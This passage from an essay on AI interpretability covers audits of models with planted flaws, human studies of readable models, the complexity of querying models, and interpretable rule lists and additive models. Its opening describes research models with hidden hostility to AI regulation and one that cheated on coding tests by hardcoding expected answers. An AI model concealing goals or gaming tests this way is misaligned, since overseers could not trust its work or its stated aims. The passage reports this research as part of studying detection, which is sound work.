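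One model was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose output included features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator did better with two tools that worked from outside the model, finding the hostility in 15 of 16 runs with each.

Evidence from inside a model also doesn't help if the investigator fails to recognise it. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable investigators might make better use of such clues.

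#### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant a flaw often damages the model in other ways. Some models repeated themselves or answered ordinary questions badly. Across 19 models with planted quirks, a simple tool for reading internal numbers as words worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability, so its poor results on damaged models may underestimate how well it would work on a healthy one. Other training methods leave traces of the planted behaviour throughout a model's internal numbers, which makes inspection look more effective than it is.

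Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for strange behaviour instead of planting flaws, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then asked a separate AI to predict from a conversation's transcript whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

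Giving this predictor any of three internal tools did not improve its predictions, although all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of models with planted flaws. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three developers, so a weak predictor probably does not explain it. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For one tool, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

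Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's internals but not alter them, because altering them could come close to running the experiment. The behaviour was also visible in the transcript, which left less for the tools to add. Every model in AuditBench also displays its behaviour when someone creates the right situation. Inspection would be most valuable for flaws whose triggers nobody can guess, and neither study included many such flaws, if any. For flaws that good prompting can bring out, the evidence so far favours spending on better prompting.

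### What people miss when they can see the workings

A system that is easy to read can still mislead its readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some could see how the model made its predictions, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot.

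People who saw a clear model with only two factors were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 to a flat's price for each bathroom. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms therefore added $700,000, nearly as much as the whole floor area. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this obvious mistake less than people who could not.

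A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination was unusual. People who saw the workings once again did worse than the others if they had no warning, but did about as well if they had one.

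The participants were members of the public using one simple model for one task, and they had no particular reason to look for faults. A safety engineer with weeks to examine a system might do much better. Seeing the model's workings hindered the participants, who were checking its answers one at a time, but it helped the researchers find its weakness. They could see from the model's figure for bathrooms that it would overprice a small flat with too many of them, so they knew which flats to put in the experiment. They thought this would have been harder with a black box.

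#### The priming objection

One of the commenters in 2013 had predicted this kind of trouble. The commenter wrote that a team reviewing a program's security would "utterly fail" as soon as it saw the source code, because the code would prime the reviewers to expect certain behaviour. Comments and variable names describe what the programmer intended. A function might be named after the one calculation it was written to do, which it does correctly, even though someone later added two others that go wrong 0.01% of the time. Indentation can also mislead by suggesting a grouping that the code lacks. Reviewers who trust these signs will skip tests they would otherwise have run.

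The experiments with flats give this objection some support, although too much information is a different problem from misleading information. AI investigators can go wrong in a similar way. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator summaries of an earlier audit, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of the runs that used the summaries, the investigator spent those questions on ideas taken from the summaries. The summaries came from outside testing, so other people's test results can prime reviewers as easily as source code can.

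The commenter proposed a remedy that did not require transparency. Two teams would write the same program separately and test each other's version as a black box. Each team would then test a scrambled copy of its own program, believing the other team had written it. A program that passed would need no further examination. But a fault that appears 0.01% of the time, as in the commenter's own example, would go undetected in 1,000 random tests about nine times in ten. Knight and Leveson's experiment also gives reason to doubt that a second team would reliably think of what the first had overlooked.

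An easier remedy is for reviewers to write their tests before they see the code, much as people in the third experiment estimated prices before they saw the model. They can then read the code to find out what else to test.

### Checking by machine

Another commenter replied that the priming objection concerned people reading code, while the case for transparency rested on mechanical verification. A type checker, for example, is a program that checks whether each step in another program receives the kind of data it can handle. It can show that a certain input would make a function try to add a list to a number, without anyone having to think of that input. Comments and fatigue do not affect it. The MIRI post had mentioned "corner bugs", which formal methods can find and ordinary tests tend to miss.

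Reading a system gives a person ideas about where it might fail, which then have to be tested. A mechanical check can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do, but only for a property that someone has stated exactly and only if the system has a suitable structure. Johnson and Butler wrote in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it. A funder who wants mechanical checks therefore has to pay for them early, while a tool that gives investigators ideas can still be useful on a finished system.

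The AI investigators in AuditBench belong with the human readers here, because they also interpret what they see and can be distracted by it or fail to understand it.

The first commenter in the discussion asked whether transparency was a "lost purpose", a means that people keep pursuing after it has stopped serving its end. The end here is safety, and people want transparency because it makes a system easier to validate. If very complex systems are hard to validate even when they are transparent, funders might do better to pursue safety in other ways. The commenter suggested building systems in layers that each check their own work, and choosing designs whose results are easy to verify, in the way that checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it.

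The suggestion about layers needs transparency because, as someone replied, proving that the whole system works from proofs about its parts requires access to the parts and to how they fit together. The suggestion about checking results does not need transparency, and where it applies it may be the better investment. A program that checks every sorted list will catch every wrong order, however the sorter works. But it will not catch an input that makes quicksort slow, because quicksort still eventually returns a correct list. And for much of the work people give to language models, such as advice on a medical treatment or a plan for a company, checking the result can be as hard as producing it.

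## What makes a method transparent, and whether size destroys it

When people cannot easily check a system's results, they have to judge it partly by how it works, so it matters which kinds of system they can understand. Muehlhauser's three caveats were that he did not know whether systems stay transparent as they get larger, whether a label such as "logic-based" predicts transparency, or how much of it comes from the user interface.

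Part of the difficulty is that the word covers several properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three of them:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has a meaning that people can grasp.
- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a single best solution. They have no such guarantee for deep networks.

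A model can have one of these properties without another. A neural network with ten inputs and five hidden units has 61 adjustable numbers. A person could compute its output by hand without learning what any hidden unit stands for, so it is simulatable but not decomposable. A huge decision tree can be the opposite, because every question is in plain words but there are too many for anyone to work through.

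Later writers have used the terms differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts every simulatable model as decomposable, but the small network is simulatable and not decomposable on Lipton's definitions. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding how a model produces an output, rather than how training produced the model. A program that gives each new case the same label as the most similar stored case meets this definition, however many cases it stores. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

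### From 200 parts to 100,000

Suppose a lending system consists of 200 if–then rules. A person could read them in an afternoon, and would have to compare 19,900 pairs to find any that contradict each other. With 100,000 rules, there are about five billion pairs. Each rule is still just as readable, but nobody can simulate the whole system.

Lipton therefore denied that rule systems, decision trees or linear models are intrinsically interpretable. He thought a large enough example of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who compare methods now often allow for this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

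Following a single decision is much easier than understanding the whole system. If the 100,000 rules are the branches of a balanced decision tree, each case passes through only about 17 yes-or-no questions. A bank clerk can explain one refusal from those questions alone, but a safety engineer who wants to know whether any applicant could trigger a dangerous answer has to examine the rest of the tree too.

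A Bayesian network grows differently. Each node is a variable, with a table of its probabilities given the nodes that feed into it, which are its parents. The product of the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

If every node in a network is yes-or-no and has at most three parents, each node needs at most eight probabilities, so 200 nodes need at most 1,600 and 100,000 need at most 800,000. Nobody can take in 800,000 numbers, but people can still query the network for the probability of a particular claim, as Muehlhauser noted.

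#### The price of a query

The simplest way to answer a query exactly is to add up the probabilities of every combination of values that fits it. With 200 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations in total. Better methods avoid most of this work in many networks, but Cooper proved in 1990 that exact queries are NP-hard in general. A method that always answered them quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

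Huggins (2013) explains why in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A Bayesian network can encode such a puzzle as a list of requirements, such as "A or B must be true" and "B or C must be false". Each variable has a 50% chance of being true, and an extra node is true exactly when every requirement holds. The probability that this node is true is above zero only if some combination of values satisfies the whole list, so anyone who can compute that probability can solve the puzzle.

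Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing an approximate answer within a fixed margin of error is also NP-hard. Four years later they showed that a fast randomised method works if no node's probabilities change too drastically with the state of its parents. For example, the method can handle a part that fails 2% of the time in cool weather and 10% in hot weather, but it might not handle one that never fails in cool weather and always fails in hot weather. Networks are hardest to query when they contain near-certainties, which is when they most resemble a set of logical rules.

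The pattern of connections matters too. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), all known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with a network's treewidth, which measures how far its connections depart from a simple branching pattern. A standard method for yes-or-no variables builds tables with up to 2^(w+1) entries each, where w is the treewidth. A network of 100,000 nodes with a treewidth of 3 would need up to about 1.6 million entries in all, which a laptop can handle easily, while a single table for a 200-node network with a treewidth of 60 could have over two billion billion.

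Muehlhauser was therefore right that the order of transparency could change with size, though not simply because people can query the larger network. At 100,000 parts, nobody can simulate either system, but people can still read the individual parts of both, as long as the nodes stand for something they recognise. Whether they can query the network depends more on its connections than on its size. For language models, whose parts have no labels, researchers have to measure how readability changes as the models grow.

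### Whether the labels predict transparency

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the usual labels mathematically in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They began with the example of a journal whose editors let a program accept or reject papers. A rejected author might want to know the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or which facts about the paper were enough to guarantee rejection regardless of the others. Barceló and colleagues called one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can answer such questions about its models more easily.

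They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For example, a hypothetical lender gives an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 5. One applicant meets every condition except owning a home and scores 7.

- **Fewest changes.** Losing the job would cut the score to 4, so one change is enough to reverse the decision.
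- **Smallest sufficient reason.** The job and the savings guarantee 5 points, whatever else is true. No single fact would be enough.
- **Counting.** Of the eight possible applicants with a steady job, the lender approves six.

The table shows how hard each question is when there are many inputs. It also covers the easier task of checking whether a proposed set of facts is sufficient. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

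| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, such as an applicant who has all the supposedly sufficient facts and is still refused. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and theorists believe they are the hardest of the four.

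Much of this supports the common view. Decision trees are easier to question than neural networks in every row, and linear models are easier in three of the four. The reason, which is close to Huggins's, is that a neural network can imitate any logical formula, so questions about it can be as hard to answer as questions about formulas. For example, a unit with a weight of −1 and an added constant of 1 turns yes into no and no into yes.

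Even on counting, where linear models and neural networks seem tied, linear models have an advantage. A computer can count quickly for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, like the lender's, and can quickly approximate the count for any linear model. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for neural networks in general.

The table does not show whether trees or linear models are more transparent overall. Counting is easy for a tree, because a computer can add up the cases that end at each branch. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard, even though anyone can read the path to the tree's answer. The path may include questions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first checks an applicant's savings, then checks whether they have a job regardless of their savings, and approves everyone who does. The path to an approval always includes savings, even though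 having a job was enough.

The usual complexity classes also do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because a few layers are enough to make all these questions hard. Barceló and colleagues used a finer analysis to show that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. That result assumes limits on the precision of the weights and an unproved but widely accepted conjecture. Depth also affects opaque serial depth, a measure of how much reasoning a network could do where people cannot read it.

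These are worst cases for whole classes, and questions about an individual neural network may be easy to answer. Barceló and colleagues did not claim to have the correct definition of interpretability, and acknowledged that the ranking depends on which questions one chooses. An answer that is quick to compute may also be useless to a person, if the smallest sufficient reason has 5,000 parts. Other researchers have since extended this kind of analysis to models that add up a separate curve for each input (*Additive Models Explained*, 2025) and to combinations of several models (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025).

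#### The same model in two notations

Work by Barceló and colleagues bears on Muehlhauser's doubt about the categories, though it did not compare logic with Bayesian networks, the pair that prompted his doubt. Their proofs include a quick way to turn any logical circuit into a neural network, so a decision tree and a neural network can make the same decisions. A computer with the tree can quickly find the fewest changes to the input that would reverse a decision, while one with only the network may have no quick way to do so. A model's form therefore affects its transparency, even when its behaviour stays the same.

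Lipton observed, however, that linear models often need elaborate calculated inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which usually take raw inputs such as a patient's temperature readings. A linear model can therefore be less decomposable than the network it replaces. Even a clear weight can mislead. For example, the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

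In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts are used to compute its output, so that changing one of them directly alters that output. A funder could apply this criterion to a particular design without deciding whether the design counts as logical or statistical, but would still have to find out whether people can understand the parts.

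### What an interface can change

No interface can always answer an NP-hard question both exactly and quickly. This limits the "transparency boost" that Muehlhauser hoped to get from better interfaces. Where a quick method exists, a good interface can save people a lot of work, and experiments with people suggest where they most need that help.

According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), researchers have no standard protocol for measuring simulatability. Some measure how far people's estimates fall from a model's output, and others give people multiple-choice questions about the output.

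Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments with short sets of rules they wrote by hand. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. A typical rule matched conditions such as rain and a grumpy mood to dairy or vegetables. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or judged whether changing one condition would make a difference.

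Each extra line of rules added about a second to the time people took, although the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds in both settings. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions each time instead of giving it a name, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help.

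None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. When they set time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. Reviewers who face a deadline might therefore make more mistakes with longer rules, rather than just taking longer.

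The longest sets had ten lines. If every further line also added a second, answering one question would take more than three minutes with 200 rules and about 28 hours with 100,000. That is too far to extrapolate from these experiments, but they give no reason to think that people could manage 100,000 rules by reading them.

People found questions about a changed condition the hardest. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to make predictions, and they made more mistakes. A computer can quickly find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision of a decision tree or a linear model, so a program that computes the answer would probably help people with such questions more than a clearer display of the rules.

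How rules are displayed also affects how well people can use them. In the pilots, people's speed and accuracy depended on where the parts of the page were placed, how they were coloured, and whether the rules appeared as a list or as paragraphs, even though the rules themselves were equally transparent in every layout. The earlier experiment on flat prices also suggests that display matters, since a warning about the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings. It is still unclear how much a good interface adds compared with a better model.

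Transparency also depends on who is looking. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) want explanations to be honest, relevant to the behaviour users encounter, and suited to the reader in content, style and detail. They warn that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust. A loan applicant and a safety engineer may need different explanations of the same model, and one may find it transparent while the other does not.

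### When another model writes the explanation

Labelling the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model would take a person about 250 working years at one minute per feature, so researchers use language models to do it. Typically, a language model reads the passages of text on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text and comparing the prediction with the feature's actual activity.

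The result is a searchable index, a kind of interface to a network that nobody could read directly. But it depends on a second opaque model, which may produce plausible but wrong labels. For example, a feature might be most active on legal contracts but also weakly active on threats. If the labelling model is given only the strongest examples, it will label the feature "legal language", and a reviewer who searches for threats will not find it.

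One view is that this does not count as transparency. Lipton described a system in which one model learned to choose actions and a second learned to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. The second model could therefore give a plausible account that did not describe how the first one chose. Mei and colleagues raise the same problem with automatically written reasons, which may not even match the decision they are meant to explain. The labels also fail Gao and colleagues' test, because rewriting a label does not change the network's output. And if people cannot trust the first model without inspecting it, they have similar reason to doubt the second. Two language models trained on similar text may also share blind spots, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

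The opposing view is that people can check a label without trusting its author. Researchers can record the network's activity on new text, and they can alter a feature to see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the label is correct. Requiring every step of the explanation to be transparent would also rule out labels written by people. Lipton pointed out that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and that the way they explain a decision may differ from the way they made it.

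The second view is more convincing where people do the checking, but they can check only a sample. Even if 299 randomly chosen labels all proved correct, about 300,000 of 30 million could still be wrong under the rule of three. Random checks would also be unlikely to catch a labeller that misdescribed only the few features connected with deception. People would have to find those features without relying on the labels, then test them directly by altering them and observing the network.

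## Simple models whose rules can be read

A system whose parts already had clear meanings would not need anyone to write or check labels for them. The usual objection, which Nusser makes, is that readable methods tend to predict less well. Researchers have tested this claim most thoroughly on tables of data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a fact about it, such as age. The task is to predict one column from the others. Readable models have often matched opaque ones on such tables, though partly for reasons that do not apply to language models.

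### A rule list for predicting rearrest

A rule list is a series of if–then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that finds the list with the lowest value of

R = ℓ + λK

Here ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the cases.

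They tried it on the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. They ran the program ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. Seven of the runs produced this list, or the same rules in another order:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
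3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. A man of 19 with a clean record meets the first rule, so the list predicts a new charge. A woman of 40 with three prior offences meets none of the first three rules, so the list predicts no new charge. A fourth prior offence would reverse that prediction.

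American courts already used a proprietary score called COMPAS for the same purpose. It runs from 1 to 10 and draws on more than 130 factors. Angelino and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. On the held-back data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by about two percentage points from run to run, so the difference is too small to show that either was more accurate.

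Neither result is impressive. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time. The tie with COMPAS is also poor evidence about opaque methods in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. It does show that courts were paying for a secret formula that did no better than four lines of text. Angelino and colleagues provide more relevant evidence for the wider claim. They ran several opaque machine learning methods on the same data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

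#### Finding the best list

Short lists are easy to read, but the best one is hard to find because there are so many possibilities. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can make about 5 × 10²⁰ different lists of ten rules. It can avoid checking them all because adding rules to the end of a list cannot correct the mistakes made by earlier rules. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, for a total of 34.5% after adding half a point per rule. If the first two rules of another list already get 34% wrong, its total will be at least 35% whatever rules follow, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules.

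When the search ends, the program has proved that no other list built from those conditions scores better on the training data. Older methods add one condition at a time without proving this. If their models do badly, nobody knows whether readable models are too weak for the task or the search missed a good one. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would do. Some of the long rule systems behind Muehlhauser's worry about scale may therefore have been longer than necessary.

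The proof takes much more computing time as lists get longer. In one set of timings, lowering λ from 0.04 to 0.0025 lengthened the best list from two rules to between six and ten, and raised the running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

### Adding up one curve per input

A rule list of this kind can only answer yes or no. A generalised additive model gives a graded estimate. It has a separate curve for each input, reads a number off each curve, and adds the numbers up:

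g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The x's are inputs such as age and temperature, the f's are their curves, and β₀ is a starting value. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability. The function g converts E[y] to a scale on which the curves' values can be added. Logistic regression, an older method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

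In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used such a model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death. Their data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. A doctor can see from the curve for age, for example, that being under 50 lowers a patient's risk score by 0.25 and being 85 or older raises it by about 0.35. The model also has terms for ten pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured maps.

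They compared this model with others on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set, used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For pneumonia, the AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
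|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The additive model with pairs beat them slightly on one task and matched them on the other. Much of the accuracy supposedly lost to transparency here was lost by allowing only straight lines. However, the readmission data had thousands of inputs, so people could read any one curve but not understand the whole model, as with a huge decision tree.

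#### The asthma term

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project meant to help hospitals decide which patients they could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. But another team member's program, which learned readable rules, produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

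The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but could not tell what else might need fixing. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate.

Two decades later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again, and this time anyone could see it in the graph for asthma. An expert can delete the asthma term from the model or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement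 of Science, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-learning program had not found those patterns.

This case is a stronger argument for inspection than most of the experiments with planted flaws. Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, however many patients the testers used. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model scores better on the test data for predicting that asthma lowers risk, because the test patients received the same intensive care. He adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care. The mistake is using it to decide how to treat patients.

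Inspection worked, however, because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have accepted an equally misleading curve for a blood test if nobody knew how its result related to pneumonia risk. Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of the misleading pattern in other terms, such as the one for wheezing.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped create CORELS, argued from cases like these that developers should build models people can read for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She said they should stop building opaque models for such decisions and explaining them afterwards.

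She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule for tables whose columns have clear meanings. She was criticising a graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling smoothly as methods became easier to explain. The graph had no numbers on its axes and no data behind it. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Her team gained far more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and correcting them. A readable model can end up more accurate than an opaque one because it helps people see what is wrong with the data.

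Her second argument is that an explanation of an opaque model may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe the computation that produced the output. The explanations she means are simpler models that imitate the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it and discard the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even an accurate imitation can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

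This objection does not apply equally to every post hoc method. Researchers who alter a network's internal numbers and observe the result are examining the original system, not a substitute for it.

Opaque scores are also harder to use correctly. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. It also requires someone to enter over 130 factors. A clerk who mistypes 1% of entries will make at least one mistake on nearly three-quarters of the forms, compared with 3% of forms if there are only three factors.

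She admits that readable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to define what counts as readable and choose the inputs, and the search for a good model can be computationally hard. Companies also have little reason to make the effort, since they can't charge for each use of three rules that anyone could copy. She therefore suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker version seems more useful for testing Nusser's claim, because it would make public how much capability is lost by choosing a transparent model in each case, including cases where the loss is large.

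### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin also gives a mathematical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which four characters tell different stories about the same crime, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models in some class F that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

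Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

L is the error on the data and θ is the margin allowed. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set includes every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this by treating the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If a fraction r of all models are good, the chance that m random draws include a good one is

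1 − (1 − r)^m

Getting a 99% chance of finding a good model takes 459 draws when one model in a hundred is good, and about 4.6 million when one in a million is.

Simple models are not really a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, so they also prove a version without that assumption. It has three main conditions:

- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models.
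- Every model in the set has a simple model close to it.
- A small change to a model makes only a small difference to its error.

They consider these conditions natural but admit that most are hard to check in practice. "Simple" here is a technical term for models from a smaller or less flexible class, and a person may still be unable to read them.

An easy, indirect way to test whether the Rashomon set is large is to try several standard methods on the same table. If they do about equally well without overfitting (merely memorising the training cases), the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The rearrest data fit this description.

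#### The part played by noise

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that Rashomon ratios are so often large for data about people because the outcomes are partly random. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which is not in the data.

If a model is wrong about 10% of cases and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model will be wrong about 26% of them. The variance of its error, e(1 − e) for an error rate e, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This makes it harder to tell from the same amount of data which models are good, and a flexible model is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts notice that it does worse on held-back data and switch to a simpler class of models. In experiments on four real datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that the best depth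 for a decision tree fell as they added noise.

They also found, in 19 datasets, that simpler classes of models have larger Rashomon ratios, because making a class more flexible adds bad models much faster than good ones. The more important point for Rudin's argument is that extra flexibility stops helping when outcomes are noisy and data are limited.

The same reasoning suggests that the argument should weaken as the amount of data grows. In their formula for how far a model's performance on new cases can fall short of its performance in training, the part that depends on noise shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, so a hundred times as much data makes it a tenth as large. The next word in a sentence is also hard to predict, but developers train language models on so much text that noise gives them much less reason to prefer a simple model.

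### Where opaque methods win

Even on tabular data, readable models are not always as accurate as opaque ones. On a second set of records from the 1990s pneumonia project, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network would rank them wrongly 14% of the time and logistic regression 23%. That is a large difference if the ranking decides who gets a hospital bed. An additive model might have closed some of the gap, as it did on the other records, but Caruana and colleagues do not report one for this set.

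Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table with some outcomes missing, it fills them in without further training. They reported that it beat all previous methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

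Most of the ties described above were with boosted trees, random forests and other older methods. If a newer method beats those on a particular table, a readable model that only equals them is no longer among the best. A lower best error also lowers the maximum error a model can have and still belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the lowest error falls from 34% to 30% and θ stays at 1%. A rule list with an error of 34.5% was in the set before and is now well outside it. Noise limits how far the lowest error can fall, since no method can predict an event that depends on facts missing from the table. But each time opaque methods improve, someone has to measure again how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

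#### Images, language and general-purpose systems

Additive models and rule lists depend on columns that have the same meaning in every row, such as "number of prior offences". The brightness of the 5,000th pixel in a photograph has no such fixed meaning. If a dog is slightly further left in a second photograph, almost every pixel that showed part of it now shows something else. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would have to treat the two photographs as quite different, and nobody could learn anything about dogs from its curves.

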